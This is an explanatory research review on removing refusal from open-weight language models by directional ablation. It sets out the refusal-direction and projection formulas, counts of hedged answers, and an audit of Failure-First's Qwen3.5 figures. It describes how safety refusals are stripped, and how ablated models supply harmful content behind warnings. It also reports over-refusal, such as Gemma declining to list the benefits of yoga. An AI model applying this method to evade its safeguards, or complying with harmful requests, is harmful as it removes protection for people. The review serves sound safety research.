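# Does safety behaviour in language models survive the removal of refusal? Hedged answers, refusals and model size

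## What refusal is, how it is removed, and how the result is counted

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, first learn from enormous collections of text, which include material on weapons, fraud and poisons. Developers therefore train the models further before release to decline requests for harmful help. Here, a refusal is an answer that declines the request and supplies none of the harmful content the user asked for.

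How long refusal lasts depends partly on who holds the model. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch how they use it and tighten the model's behaviour later. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Researchers have found that a small, targeted alteration removes much of a model's refusal. User communities call the altered model "abliterated", a word that blends "ablation" and "obliteration", as Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism explains in CTC Sentinel (2026).

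After their refusal is removed, some models comply with nearly everything, while others give the harmful answer but add warnings and ethical caveats. Researchers disagree about whether those caveats show that safety behaviour has survived. The disagreement depends on what the model learned in training, what the alteration removes, and how people count the answers afterwards.

### How training produces refusal

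The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with desired answers, including some harmful prompts paired with polite refusals, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that making about 5 percent of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. This training can also cause over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the wording of the training examples, because the model links refusal to cues in the harmful prompts, including innocuous phrases that also appear in ordinary questions.

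Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. The older approach rewarded a model for refusing the right prompts, which taught it to judge the prompt. The team gave o3, which was trained that way, two requests for the same technical data on igniting pyrotechnics. It fully answered the one written in dry engineering language and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

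The newer approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however useful it is. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. A hedged answer carries warnings, disclaimers or ethical caveats but still supplies some or all of what the user asked for. The general answer can look much like a hedged one, and only their content distinguishes them.

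Some harmful requests fail even on models that have had no safety training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested three base models, which had learned from text but received no safety training, on 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised. A classifier judged that the harmful request succeeded 65.5 percent of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, 72.1 percent with Gemma-2-9B and 33.3 percent with Qwen3-8B. After the models were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the figures fell to 1.2, 0.0 and 3.8 percent. Base models tend to ramble, and a rambling answer that doesn't fulfil the request also counts as a failed attack, so Qwen's low initial figure need not reflect caution. Still, undoing safety training would not by itself make a model comply with every harmful request.

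### Directions in the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and every layer of the model reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. This list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write its state after layer ℓ as a sum:

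h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting list. Each a comes from a layer's attention component, which mainly moves information between tokens, and each m comes from a component that mainly transforms information at one token. Because layers only add to the list, later layers can use whatever an early layer added unless something cancels it.

A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space nobody can picture, but the same arithmetic applies. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the numbers in the list. When researchers call a concept a direction, they mean that the distance an arrow reaches along the direction tracks how strongly the concept is present, and that pushing the arrow further along it changes the model's behaviour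 to match. That distance is the dot product of the arrow and the direction, which is calculated by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation. It works for many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that curve or spread across several dimensions. They caution that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out the model also representing refusal elsewhere.

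### The refusal direction and its ablation

The definition that much later work adopts comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Average the model's internal activity over a set of harmful requests, average it again over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Features that the two sets share, such as being instructions in English, largely cancel out. The remaining vector points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Scaling r to length one keeps only its direction.

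A close variant of this definition compares prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers. For a well-trained model, the two definitions pick out nearly the same prompts, because the harmful requests are the ones it refuses. A difference between averages therefore cannot show whether r represents harm in the request or the coming refusal. The direction r also depends on how the base model is trained. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their base models in three ways and got three different refusal directions. The one from training on written safety reasoning was furthest from the other two.

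Ablation means removing a component of the model's internal activity, in this case the part that lies along r. For an activation x and a direction r of length one, the definition is

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how much of x lies along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Take a residual stream of only two numbers, with x = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then:

- r·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6
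- r(r·x) = 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)
- x' = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The result has no component left along r, because 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. A second activation, (3.6, 1.8), is (3, 1) moved one unit further along r. Ablation also sends it to (1.44, −1.08). If two requests have activations that differ only along r, ablation makes those activations identical, and no later layer can treat the requests differently.

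Ablation does not change information perpendicular to r. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to r, and x has a component of 1.8 along it both before and after ablation. In two dimensions there is only one such direction, but a real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and ablation removes one. If a model also represents harm in directions perpendicular to r, that information remains.

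Arditi and colleagues applied ablation to 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal dropped in all of them, by differing amounts. An ablated model is therefore one in which ablation has reduced or removed refusal.

### Strict and broad attack success

To test an ablated model, researchers give it a set of harmful requests, and a grader sorts the answers. The grader may be a person, a list of tell-tale phrases, a classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers the grader marks as successes, so it depends on whether the grader counts hedged answers as successes.

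Failure First's *safety reemergence at scale*, a web page on ablated models of different sizes, reports two attack success rates. The strict rate counts only full compliance. The broad rate also counts hedged answers, which fall between full compliance and refusal. Two invented models with 100 answers each show how much the two rates can differ.

| Invented model | Compliant | Hedged | Refusals | Strict rate | Broad rate |
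|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

A looks much safer than the other model on the strict rate, but the two models score the same on the broad rate. The 40-point gap between A's two scores comes from its hedged answers. Neither rate measures how much harmful content those answers contain, so complete instructions with a stern warning are counted the same way as a vague outline with the same warning.

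Hedged answers are common even in unaltered models. In the pilot benchmark that Hadley describes in CTC Sentinel, graders assessed nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to terrorism-related prompts. All but two of the models had their safeguards in place. Full refusals made up 57 percent of the answers, and the next largest category, at 15 percent, was "hedged compliance". Hadley's term is narrower than "hedged answer" in this report, because it covers only answers that supply the full content despite an opening objection.

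Arditi and colleagues scored each answer twice. The refusal score recorded whether the answer contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the safety score recorded whether a classifier detected harmful content. A hedged answer can count as a refusal on the first score and as unsafe on the second, which is one reason graders disagree about such answers.

### Why the count needs a baseline

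A success rate after ablation means little without the rate before it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models had complied 31 to 52 percent of the time without any attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them after ablation is not a loss of safety behaviour.

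The remedy is an unablated baseline, which is the same safety-trained model tested on the same prompts before ablation. (A base model, by contrast, has had no safety training.) The invented model A's 50 compliant answers, 40 hedged answers and 10 refusals after ablation could follow from different starting points. If it had refused 95 of the requests before ablation and hedged on the other 5, ablation would have turned most of its refusals into compliant or hedged answers, and most of the hedging would be new. If it had started with 20 compliant answers, 40 hedged answers and 40 refusals, the number of hedged answers would not have changed, and the hedging might simply have been present before ablation.

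The before and after tests also have to count in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues took the Llama 2 model with the 31 percent rate, drew 50 answers to each prompt instead of one, and counted a success if any of the 50 complied. The rate came out at 83 percent, with no attack other than asking again. (Their grader was not identical to the original one, though they expected the two to agree for the most part.)

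Grader error can distort the comparison too. If a grader catches a share T of the real successes and wrongly flags a share F of the failures, and the true success rate is α, then the rate it reports will on average be

T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the grader is 80 percent accurate on each. The grader reports 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistake on them. Using the same grader throughout does not prevent this. Ablation changes the style of a model's answers, and model size may too, so researchers need to check whether the grader's error rates are equal across models.

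### Probes, and three separate questions

Counting answers does not show what happens inside the model. To study that, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some piece of information can be read from a model's internal activations. They record activations for requests already labelled harmful or harmless, then train the probe to predict the label from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, measures the activations along a single direction. If the probe predicts well on new requests, the activations contain information about the label.

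A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Probes detect correlations, and can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a probe relied on with those that most affected a model's own true-or-false answers, and concluded that many of the probe's features did not drive the answers. A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. One check is to retrain it on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, its original success is weak evidence about the model.

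In an ablated model, a probe that detects harm along a direction at right angles to r will work as well just after the projection as before, just as the component of x along (0.8, −0.6) was still 1.8. This would be true even if no later layer used the information the probe detects.

So there are three things to find out about any ablated model: whether its answers refuse, warn or simply comply; how much harmful content they supply, whatever their wording; and whether its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that even in ordinary chat models, the internal signs of harm and of refusal do not always occur together.

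## Four answers to what is left after refusal is removed

Researchers have proposed four answers. On the thin-control view, developers add refusal late in training as a small, separable mechanism, so ablation can remove it from a model of any size. On the several-directions view, ablation removes one part of a model's safety, and larger models can use the parts that remain. On the writing-habit view, the warnings a model still gives imitate cautious text from its training data and prevent no harm. On the recognition view, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer determines its answer.

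### Refusal as a thin control

The argument for a thin control starts from two opposite interventions. Arditi and colleagues reduced refusal by ablating r. They also added r to the activations for harmless requests, and the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body. If r merely accompanied refusal, changing r should not change whether the models refuse.

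The ablated models also scored about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and mathematics. This suggests that refusal is largely separate from the abilities that make a model useful, so greater ability need not make refusal harder to remove. The 13 models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The team called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not extend to larger models, so "any size" goes further than they did.

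*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) suggests why the control is so thin. Its main evidence comes from OLMo-3, a model whose developer released copies from successive stages of training. Directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during training on general text, and later training only rotated them. But the final refusal direction barely resembled its nearest counterpart in the base model. It also lay where activations normally vary very little, which is effectively spare capacity.

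Reblitz-Richardson then tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. As the swapped part included more moral information, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about what a single harm signal could produce. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow cue, and removing refusal leaves the moral knowledge in place. OLMo-3 is an easy case, though, because it refused only a minority of the test requests even before ablation. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on much more moral content, and ablating refusal made the model's moral judgements worse.

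The wording of the training examples may also matter. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the fact that refusals tend to open with the same words. Training makes the first token of each refusal more probable. At the model's last layer, the change in an activation that does this fastest points along

w_t − Σ p_k w_k

Here w_t is the output vector for the desired first token t. The sum averages all the tokens' output vectors, weighting each by the probability p_k that the model currently gives its token. If every refusal starts with the same token, w_t is the same in every example, and the examples push the activations in much the same direction.

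Labunets measures how varied the openings are by their stable rank, which for first tokens equals 1 divided by the share of the most common one. If 80 of 100 refusals began with "I", the stable rank would be 1.25. Ten equally common openings would raise it to 10. In a model with one billion parameters, refusal was harder to ablate when the openings were more varied. This suggests that the control is thin partly because of how developers write refusals, and that changing the training data could make it thicker.

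### Several directions and a usable remainder

Failure-First, a research project on the safety of robots and other AI systems, argued in a technical report on Qwen models that refusal has several directions. It computed a separate refusal direction for each of four kinds of harm (weapons, fraud, intrusion and cyber offences) and found that the four were nearly perpendicular, so ablating one should leave the others mostly intact.

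The report then claims that only a larger model has enough capacity to turn the remaining directions into cautious answers. On this account, warnings and partial answers return in larger models, but full refusal does not, because the main direction is gone. This would explain why the larger ablated models in the project's tests had lower strict attack success rates.

The geometry leaves one question open, which a simplified case brings out. Suppose the four directions, d₁ to d₄, are exactly perpendicular and have length one. Someone ablates their average, scaled to length one, so r = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)/2. A weapons request whose activation was simply d₁ becomes

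d₁ − r(r·d₁) = 0.75d₁ − 0.25d₂ − 0.25d₃ − 0.25d₄

A later layer that reads only d₁ still gets three-quarters of the weapons signal, but one that adds up its readings along all four directions gets 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The remainder can therefore affect refusal only if the model uses the directions separately.

The evidence on that condition is mixed. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven sets of prompts, including harmful, incomplete and unanswerable requests. The directions differed, but pushing activations along any of them raised refusal in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusal. That resembles the layer that adds its readings together. However, some refusals of incomplete and unanswerable requests survived when the team ablated the safety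 direction, so not all refusal depended on it.

Having several refusal directions does not guarantee that a model's refusal will survive ablation either. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), one trained model had several directions that could each induce refusal. Its refusal still weakened steadily as the researchers ablated them one by one, which they took to mean that the directions did not work independently.

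Failure-First acknowledges two gaps in its argument. It measured the four directions only in a model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models whose caution it tries to explain. It also never ablated the four individually to see whether each contributes to safety. Its report does make the testable prediction that ablating all four should suppress caution more completely than ablating one.

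### Warnings as a writing habit

*Genre Mimicry vs. Ethical Reasoning in Abliterated Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) argues that language models learn a genre's conventions about warnings along with its subject matter. Security tutorials usually tell readers to test only systems they have permission to test, financial writing is full of regulatory notices, and crime fiction rarely includes warnings. On this "genre mimicry" hypothesis, whether a model adds a warning depends substantially on whether the kind of writing the request resembles usually contains one, and the severity of the request may not be the main influence.

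In this account, safety training strengthens habits that the model already had. Ablation removes refusal, but the habits partly persist because they came from the original training text. Models trained on similar text should show the same pattern of warnings. Farzulla specifies results that would count against the hypothesis, such as finding that rewriting the same harmful request in another genre makes no difference to the model's safety behaviour.

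In Farzulla's study of nine models, warnings were most common in answers about finance and fraud and least common in answers about violence. A classifier still judged most of the answers with warnings unsafe, and Farzulla calls such disclaimers "decorative". The pattern fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Farzulla did not check that the prompts in each genre were equally severe, or measure how often warnings appear in the training text. The study's two unaltered models were not earlier versions of the ablated ones, so they cannot serve as a baseline. Farzulla also concedes that different topics may have partly distinct refusal directions and that ablation may miss some of them, which is close to the several-directions view.

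Farzulla makes no claim about model size, but Failure-First does in its later reading of the Qwen results. On that reading, models learn that safety-sounding language is a feature of high-quality text, and they reproduce it as they get larger. Warnings would then become more common while the harmful content stayed. The project compares this to a robot that objects to a plan and then carries it out. On the same web page, Failure-First still attributes some of the caution to surviving refusal directions, so it has not fully abandoned its earlier explanation.

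### Recognition without refusal

When a safety-trained model receives a harmful request, it usually represents the request as harmful and then refuses it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that these are two processes. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few formatting tokens that mark where its answer should begin. At the last token of the request, the model's activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last formatting token they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request still tended to resemble those for harmful requests.

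Such grouping could be a mere correlation, so the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm. A model that recognised harm would answer "yes", while the habit of refusing would produce a "no". Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed "no" answers about harmless requests to "yes". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the "no" unchanged. With harmful requests, pushing against the refusal direction did not make the models deny the harm.

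That last result comes close to ablation, and it suggests that weakening refusal leaves the judgement of harm intact. Training models to accept harmful requests also barely changed their internal harm signal. If the harmfulness direction overlaps little with r, as it did in Llama 2, the signal should survive ablation too. This is an inference, because further training and ablation alter a model differently. "Recognition" here means only that the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that this separation affects the answer when someone asks about harm. It need not make the model withhold anything.

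### Which answers can be true together

The thin-control and recognition views are compatible. If refusal turns a harm signal into a "no", removing that step leaves the signal in place but reduces its influence on the answer. Reblitz-Richardson's account of OLMo-3 includes both ideas, but it concerns moral knowledge rather than harm recognition alone.

The writing-habit and recognition views can also both be true. A model could represent a fraud request as harmful, yet add a warning only because financial writing usually has one. If the harm signal triggers the warning instead, genre would explain less than Farzulla proposes. The warning could still be decorative, because neither view requires it to replace any of the harmful content.

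The thin-control and several-directions views conflict over whether removing one direction removes all of a model's refusal. They are easier to reconcile if several signals feed into one shared control, as Joad and colleagues' results suggest. The recognition research found that harmfulness directions differ more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. Failure-First derived its four directions by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so some of them may represent recognition of particular harms. If so, their geometry supports the recognition view as much as Failure-First's own.

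The several-directions and writing-habit views disagree about the same warnings. One treats them as weakened safety behaviour and the other treats them as style.

### What each answer predicts

The table compares the predictions. The researchers made some of them directly, and the others follow from their arguments. All the predictions about size are for changes from the unablated baseline.

| View | Strict rate as size grows | Broad rate as size grows | Content of hedged answers | Probes on ablated models |
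|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin control | Stays high | Stays high | Harmful content present; no prediction about warnings | No firm prediction; depends on whether r carries harm or only refusal |
| Several directions | Falls | Stays high if the remainder only produces hedging; falls if it can still refuse | Some harmful content missing, if the remainder works as safety | Detect kinds of harm along the remaining directions |
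| Writing habit | Falls as larger models add more warnings | Stays high | As harmful as answers without warnings | No prediction |
| Recognition | No prediction from recognition alone | No prediction from recognition alone | Harmful content can remain despite recognition | Still separate harmful from harmless requests |

A strict rate that falls as models get larger would be evidence against the simplest thin-control view. It would not show whether several directions or a writing habit is the better explanation, because both predict the fall and allow the broad rate to stay high. Failure-First's unablated Qwen models also show a similar pattern at most sizes, which makes it harder to attribute the hedging to safety behaviour that returned after ablation.

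The content of hedged answers is a better test of those two views. If larger ablated models leave out harmful details that they would otherwise supply, some safety behaviour has survived. If their answers are just as complete with the warning as without it, the writing-habit view gains support. Changing a request's genre but not its substance would show whether the warnings depend on style or harm. Ablating further directions should reduce caution if the several-directions view is right, whereas a general writing habit should persist.

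Probes mainly test the recognition view. If no probe could separate harmful from harmless requests after ablation, that would be strong evidence against it. Even if a probe succeeded, researchers would still have to change the harm signal and check whether the model's answers change.

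## The Qwen3.5 study: fewer fully compliant answers in larger ablated models

Failure-First proposed the several-directions view to explain a pattern in its own test results, so those results are not independent evidence for it. They can show whether the pattern is real and whether ablation produced it.

Failure-First tested four ablated versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The versions had 0.8, 1.9, 4.2 and 9 billion parameters, and each had a single direction removed. Failure-First ran them on its collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. It says a language model then sorted the answers into compliance, partial compliance and refusal. Partial compliance corresponds to a hedged answer.

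| Ablated model | Answers | Compliant | Hedged | Refused | Strict rate | Broad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 487 | 486 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1.9B | 649 | 615 | 0 | 34 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 4.2B | 1,008 | 789 | 138 | 81 | 78.3% | 92.0% |
| 9B | 2,019 | 1,095 | 924 | 0 | 54.2% | 100% |

The strict rate falls with each increase in model size. At 9B, 924 of the 2,019 answers (45.8 percent) were hedged, compared with only one at 0.8B.

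The refusal rate rises from zero at 0.8B to 5.2 percent at 1.9B and 8.0 percent at 4.2B, then returns to zero at 9B. If larger models were steadily recovering the ability to refuse, the 9B model should have refused most often. All of the 1.9B model's answers that fall short of full compliance are refusals, while all of the 9B model's are hedged answers. The decline in the strict rate looks smooth because the rate does not distinguish between the two.

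### From "safety returns" to "hedging returns"

Failure-First's technical report presents the results as a partial return of safety behaviour and attributes this to the refusal directions that ablation left in place. It had measured those directions in a small model from an older Qwen generation.

In a later blog post, Failure-First warns against taking the results as good news. The 9B model's disclaimers came with the harmful content, so anyone who wanted that content still got it. According to a note at the end of the post, Failure-First renamed the finding "hedging re-emergence" for a conference paper after an internal audit on 11 March. The draft of that paper, *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety* (Wedd, 2026), uses the new name and explicitly rejects "safety recovery".

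The 9B model's broad rate of 100 percent means that it never refused a request, although it appears to withhold something nearly half the time when judged by the strict rate alone.

The new name is more accurate, but it doesn't show how much harm the hedged answers could do. In the blog post, a partial verdict means that the model carries out the harmful request but includes safety concerns in its answer. Wedd, describing the project's keyword-based grader, defines the same verdict as an answer that supplies only some of the requested content. The broad rate counts both kinds of answer the same way, and Failure-First did not measure how complete the 924 answers were.

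The word "returns" also implies that ablation had removed the hedging. Whether it did depends on how the models behaved before ablation.

### Two sets of figures

The technical report and the blog post give different numbers for the same four models.

| Ablated model | Strict, report | Strict, blog | Broad, report | Broad, blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9B | 94.8% | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |
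| 4.2B | 78.3% | 78.9% | 92.0% | about 100% |
| 9B | 54.2% | 47.3% | 100% | 100% |

Both sets show a large fall in the strict rate. They conflict mainly on refusals. Failure-First states in its blog post that the models never refuse, but its report lists 34 refusals at 1.9B and 81 at 4.2B.

Sample size may explain part of the difference. Wedd's draft repeats the blog's strict rates for the smallest and largest models and adds that they are based on 114 and 317 answers, compared with 487 and 2,019 in the report. But at the report's rate, even 100 answers drawn at random from the 1.9B model would include about five refusals. The blog therefore probably used a very small sample for that model, different prompts or different grading.

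It is also unclear which figures the project now prefers. The report lists its own curve, which falls from 99.8 to 54.2 percent, as evidence for the conference submission, but the draft uses the fall from 100 to 47.3 percent. The report's figures are better to use because they come with full counts and larger samples.

### What four models can show

The blog post and the draft both give a Spearman rank correlation of −0.949 between model size and strict rate, with p = 0.051. Wedd calls this marginal. A rank correlation measures only how far two lists agree in their order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order.

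The calculation is short enough to do by hand. The four sizes have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the blog's figures, two strict rates tie at 100 percent and share the top two places, so the ranks of the rates, from the smallest model to the largest, are 3.5, 3.5, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average rank of 2.5 from each gives:

- sizes: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5
- strict rates: 1, 1, −0.5, −1.5

Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives −4.5. The squares in the first list add up to 5 and those in the second to 4.5. The correlation is then

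ρ = −4.5 / √(5 × 4.5) = −0.949

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if size and strict rate were unrelated. A common shortcut converts ρ into a quantity called t, whose probabilities statisticians have tabulated. With exactly four points, the shortcut reduces to

p = 1 − |ρ|

This approximation reproduces the published value, since 1 − 0.949 = 0.051. It also reproduces the draft's figures for the broad rate, a correlation of −0.258 with p = 0.742, so the project evidently used it for both. The approximation is meant for larger samples. With four points and a perfect correlation it gives p = 0, although four models cannot completely rule out chance.

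Four models are few enough to count every possibility instead. The four rates can be matched to the four sizes in 24 ways, all equally likely if size made no difference. Because two of the blog's rates are tied, two of these matches give a correlation of −0.949 and two give +0.949, and no others are as extreme. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 4/24, or about 0.17, more than three times the published figure.

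The report's rates fall with each increase in model size, so their rank correlation with size is −1. Of the 24 ways to match four rates to four sizes, one gives −1 and one gives +1, so the exact p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08. Four models cannot produce a lower two-sided p-value, so this test could not have reached the customary threshold of 0.05. A fifth size that continued the trend would have lowered the p-value to 2/120, or about 0.02.

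Counting only the falls would halve these values. Researchers can fairly do that if they predicted a fall, but Failure-First calls the result one of its most surprising.

The broad rate is 100 percent in three of the four models and dips only at 4.2B, which produces the correlation of −0.258. A dip at any other size would give a correlation at least as strong, so the exact p-value is 1 and the blog's figures contain no evidence of a trend.

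Sampling error in the answers Failure-First collected is too small to explain the drop in the strict rate. With 2,019 answers, the error on the 9B rate is about two percentage points either way, while the gap between the smallest and largest models is 45 points. The evidence that size caused the drop is weaker, because the models could also differ for other reasons, including their training, the success of each ablation and the prompts they received.

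### The unablated models show much the same pattern

The report also includes results for Qwen3.5 models listed as unablated. The last column repeats the strict rate of the matching ablated model.

| Unablated model | Answers | Compliant | Hedged | Refused | Strict rate | Strict rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1,882 | 1,103 | 388 | 391 | 58.6% | 99.8% |
| 2B | 649 | 615 | 0 | 34 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
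| 4B | 1,040 | 821 | 138 | 81 | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| 9B | 2,683 | 1,539 | 1,144 | 0 | 57.4% | 54.2% |

Only the smallest pair, at 0.8B, looks like a before-and-after comparison, and it is the only pair that Failure-First discusses. The original model refused 20.8 percent of the time and hedged 20.6 percent, and both behaviours nearly disappeared after ablation.

From 2B upwards, the strict rate of the unablated models falls from 94.8 to 57.4 percent, nearly the same decline as in the ablated ones. At 9B, the unablated model hedged in 42.6 percent of its answers and the ablated one in 45.8 percent. On these figures, hedging at 9B was already present before ablation rather than returning after it.

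The counts look suspicious, because two separate models would be very unlikely to match this closely. The 2B model and the ablated 1.9B model both have 615 compliant answers, no hedged answers and 34 refusals. The two 4B rows both have 138 hedged answers and 81 refusals, and differ only by 32 compliant answers.

Either ablation changed almost nothing at these sizes, or some records appear in both tables. Every count in the unablated table is at least as large as its counterpart in the ablated table. This would happen if the unablated rows contained all the ablated records plus some others.

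Failure-First's accounts of its database also point to an overlap. An audit of its grading separates the ablation series, which Failure-First describes as results from ablated models, from all other records. Outside that series, it counts 1,213 compliance verdicts and 728 partial verdicts across all models. The four unablated Qwen3.5 models alone supposedly account for 4,078 compliance verdicts and 1,670 partial verdicts. Unless the project deleted or regraded thousands of records between the two reports, most of the "unablated" answers must come from the ablation series. That could be legitimate if the series included original models as controls, but answers from ablated models could also have ended up in the baseline.

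The other explanation, that ablation changed almost nothing, fits poorly with tests of other ablated versions. A model card on FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, gives results for the 9B model on 400 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The original model refused 321, while three versions ablated by different people refused none. On a similar card for the 2B model, the original refused all 25 requests involving harassment and bullying, and three ablated versions refused between one and eight of the 400 requests. People who release ablated models have an interest in advertising low refusal counts, so the cards are weak evidence of how well ablation works, but these people have less reason to exaggerate how often the original refuses.

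Failure-First's baseline of no refusals in 2,683 answers is hard to believe given those 321 refusals. Its prompts were jailbreaks, which succeed where a plain request fails, and that would explain some of the gap. But Wedd's draft also covers a far larger unablated Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, that complied or hedged on only 5 of 17 adversarial prompts (29.4 percent). The sample is tiny and the model is more than 40 times the size, but the result suggests that the project's prompts do not work on every Qwen3.5 model.

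A simple overlap would not explain everything either. Subtracting the 2,019 ablated answers from the 9B baseline leaves 664 answers, none of which is a refusal.

The fall in the strict rate cannot be attributed to ablation until someone traces the records, because the same fall appears in models labelled as never ablated. If those labels are wrong, the study has no usable baseline at three of its four sizes.

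### Different prompts for different models

The four ablated models answered different sets of prompts, and the largest answered about four times as many as the smallest. Failure-First acknowledges that the 9B model's lower strict rate may partly reflect a broader mix of prompts.

The effect could be large. Suppose the 9B model received the 487 prompts that the 0.8B model answered, plus 1,532 others, and fully complied with 486 of the first group, as the smaller model did. Its actual total of 1,095 fully compliant answers would then include 609 from the additional prompts, a rate of 40 percent. The whole difference between 99.8 and 54.2 percent would come from those additional prompts.

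This division is hypothetical, and the true one may be very different. The report does not break the answers down by prompt, so its totals are equally consistent with this case and with a real effect of size. Comparing the models only on prompts that all four answered would distinguish between the two, if there are enough such prompts.

Repeated prompts could distort the totals further. Wedd reports about 12,950 duplicates in the project's collection, which came from importing overlapping public datasets. He says the results of the draft's main experiments exclude duplicates, but the Qwen3.5 figures appear in the discussion, outside those experiments, and may include them.

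### Doubts about the grading

The 45.8 percent figure for hedging depends on verdicts whose origin is uncertain. In its audit, Failure-First lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as its main grader, but the 42,346 graded records in the ablation series are instead labelled as imported. The audit calls these verdicts reliable for ablated models but doesn't describe a test of that claim.

The project did not have a language model grade a further 78,585 records in the series because it expected them to show compliance. That expectation is odd, given that nearly half of the largest model's answers in the study were something other than compliance.

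The project also has not checked its categories against human judgement. Its 76 human-labelled answers are marked only as jailbroken or safe, so there are no human labels for partial verdicts, the category the finding depends on.

Other tests of the project's graders give reason for caution. Wedd reports that a small model used for grading marked 12 of 39 answers to benign prompts as compliant or partial, a false-alarm rate of 30.8 percent. Failure-First found that an earlier grader gave a partial verdict 58 percent of the time and was right in only 3 of 20 audited cases. There is no evidence that either model graded the Qwen3.5 answers, but both show how easily a poor grader can label answers as hedged when they are not.

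It may not be possible to regrade the Qwen3.5 answers. When Failure-First considered training a safety classifier on its graded records, it found that only 5,569 of 53,831 had usable answer text and a trusted verdict. It described 87 percent of the total as telemetry (automatically logged data) from the ablation series. If the Qwen3.5 records are among them, as their place in the series suggests, nobody can read what the models wrote.

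The project's summaries of its hedging data are also hard to reconcile. In another report, Failure-First puts the share of partial verdicts at 76.2 percent for larger ablated models, compared with the 45.8 percent it found at 9B. The higher figure may cover different models. In its 2026 annual report, *Failure-First Embodied AI* (Wedd, 2026) leaves the ablation series out of the figures meant for policymakers, except where noted.

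### Publication and attempts to repeat the result

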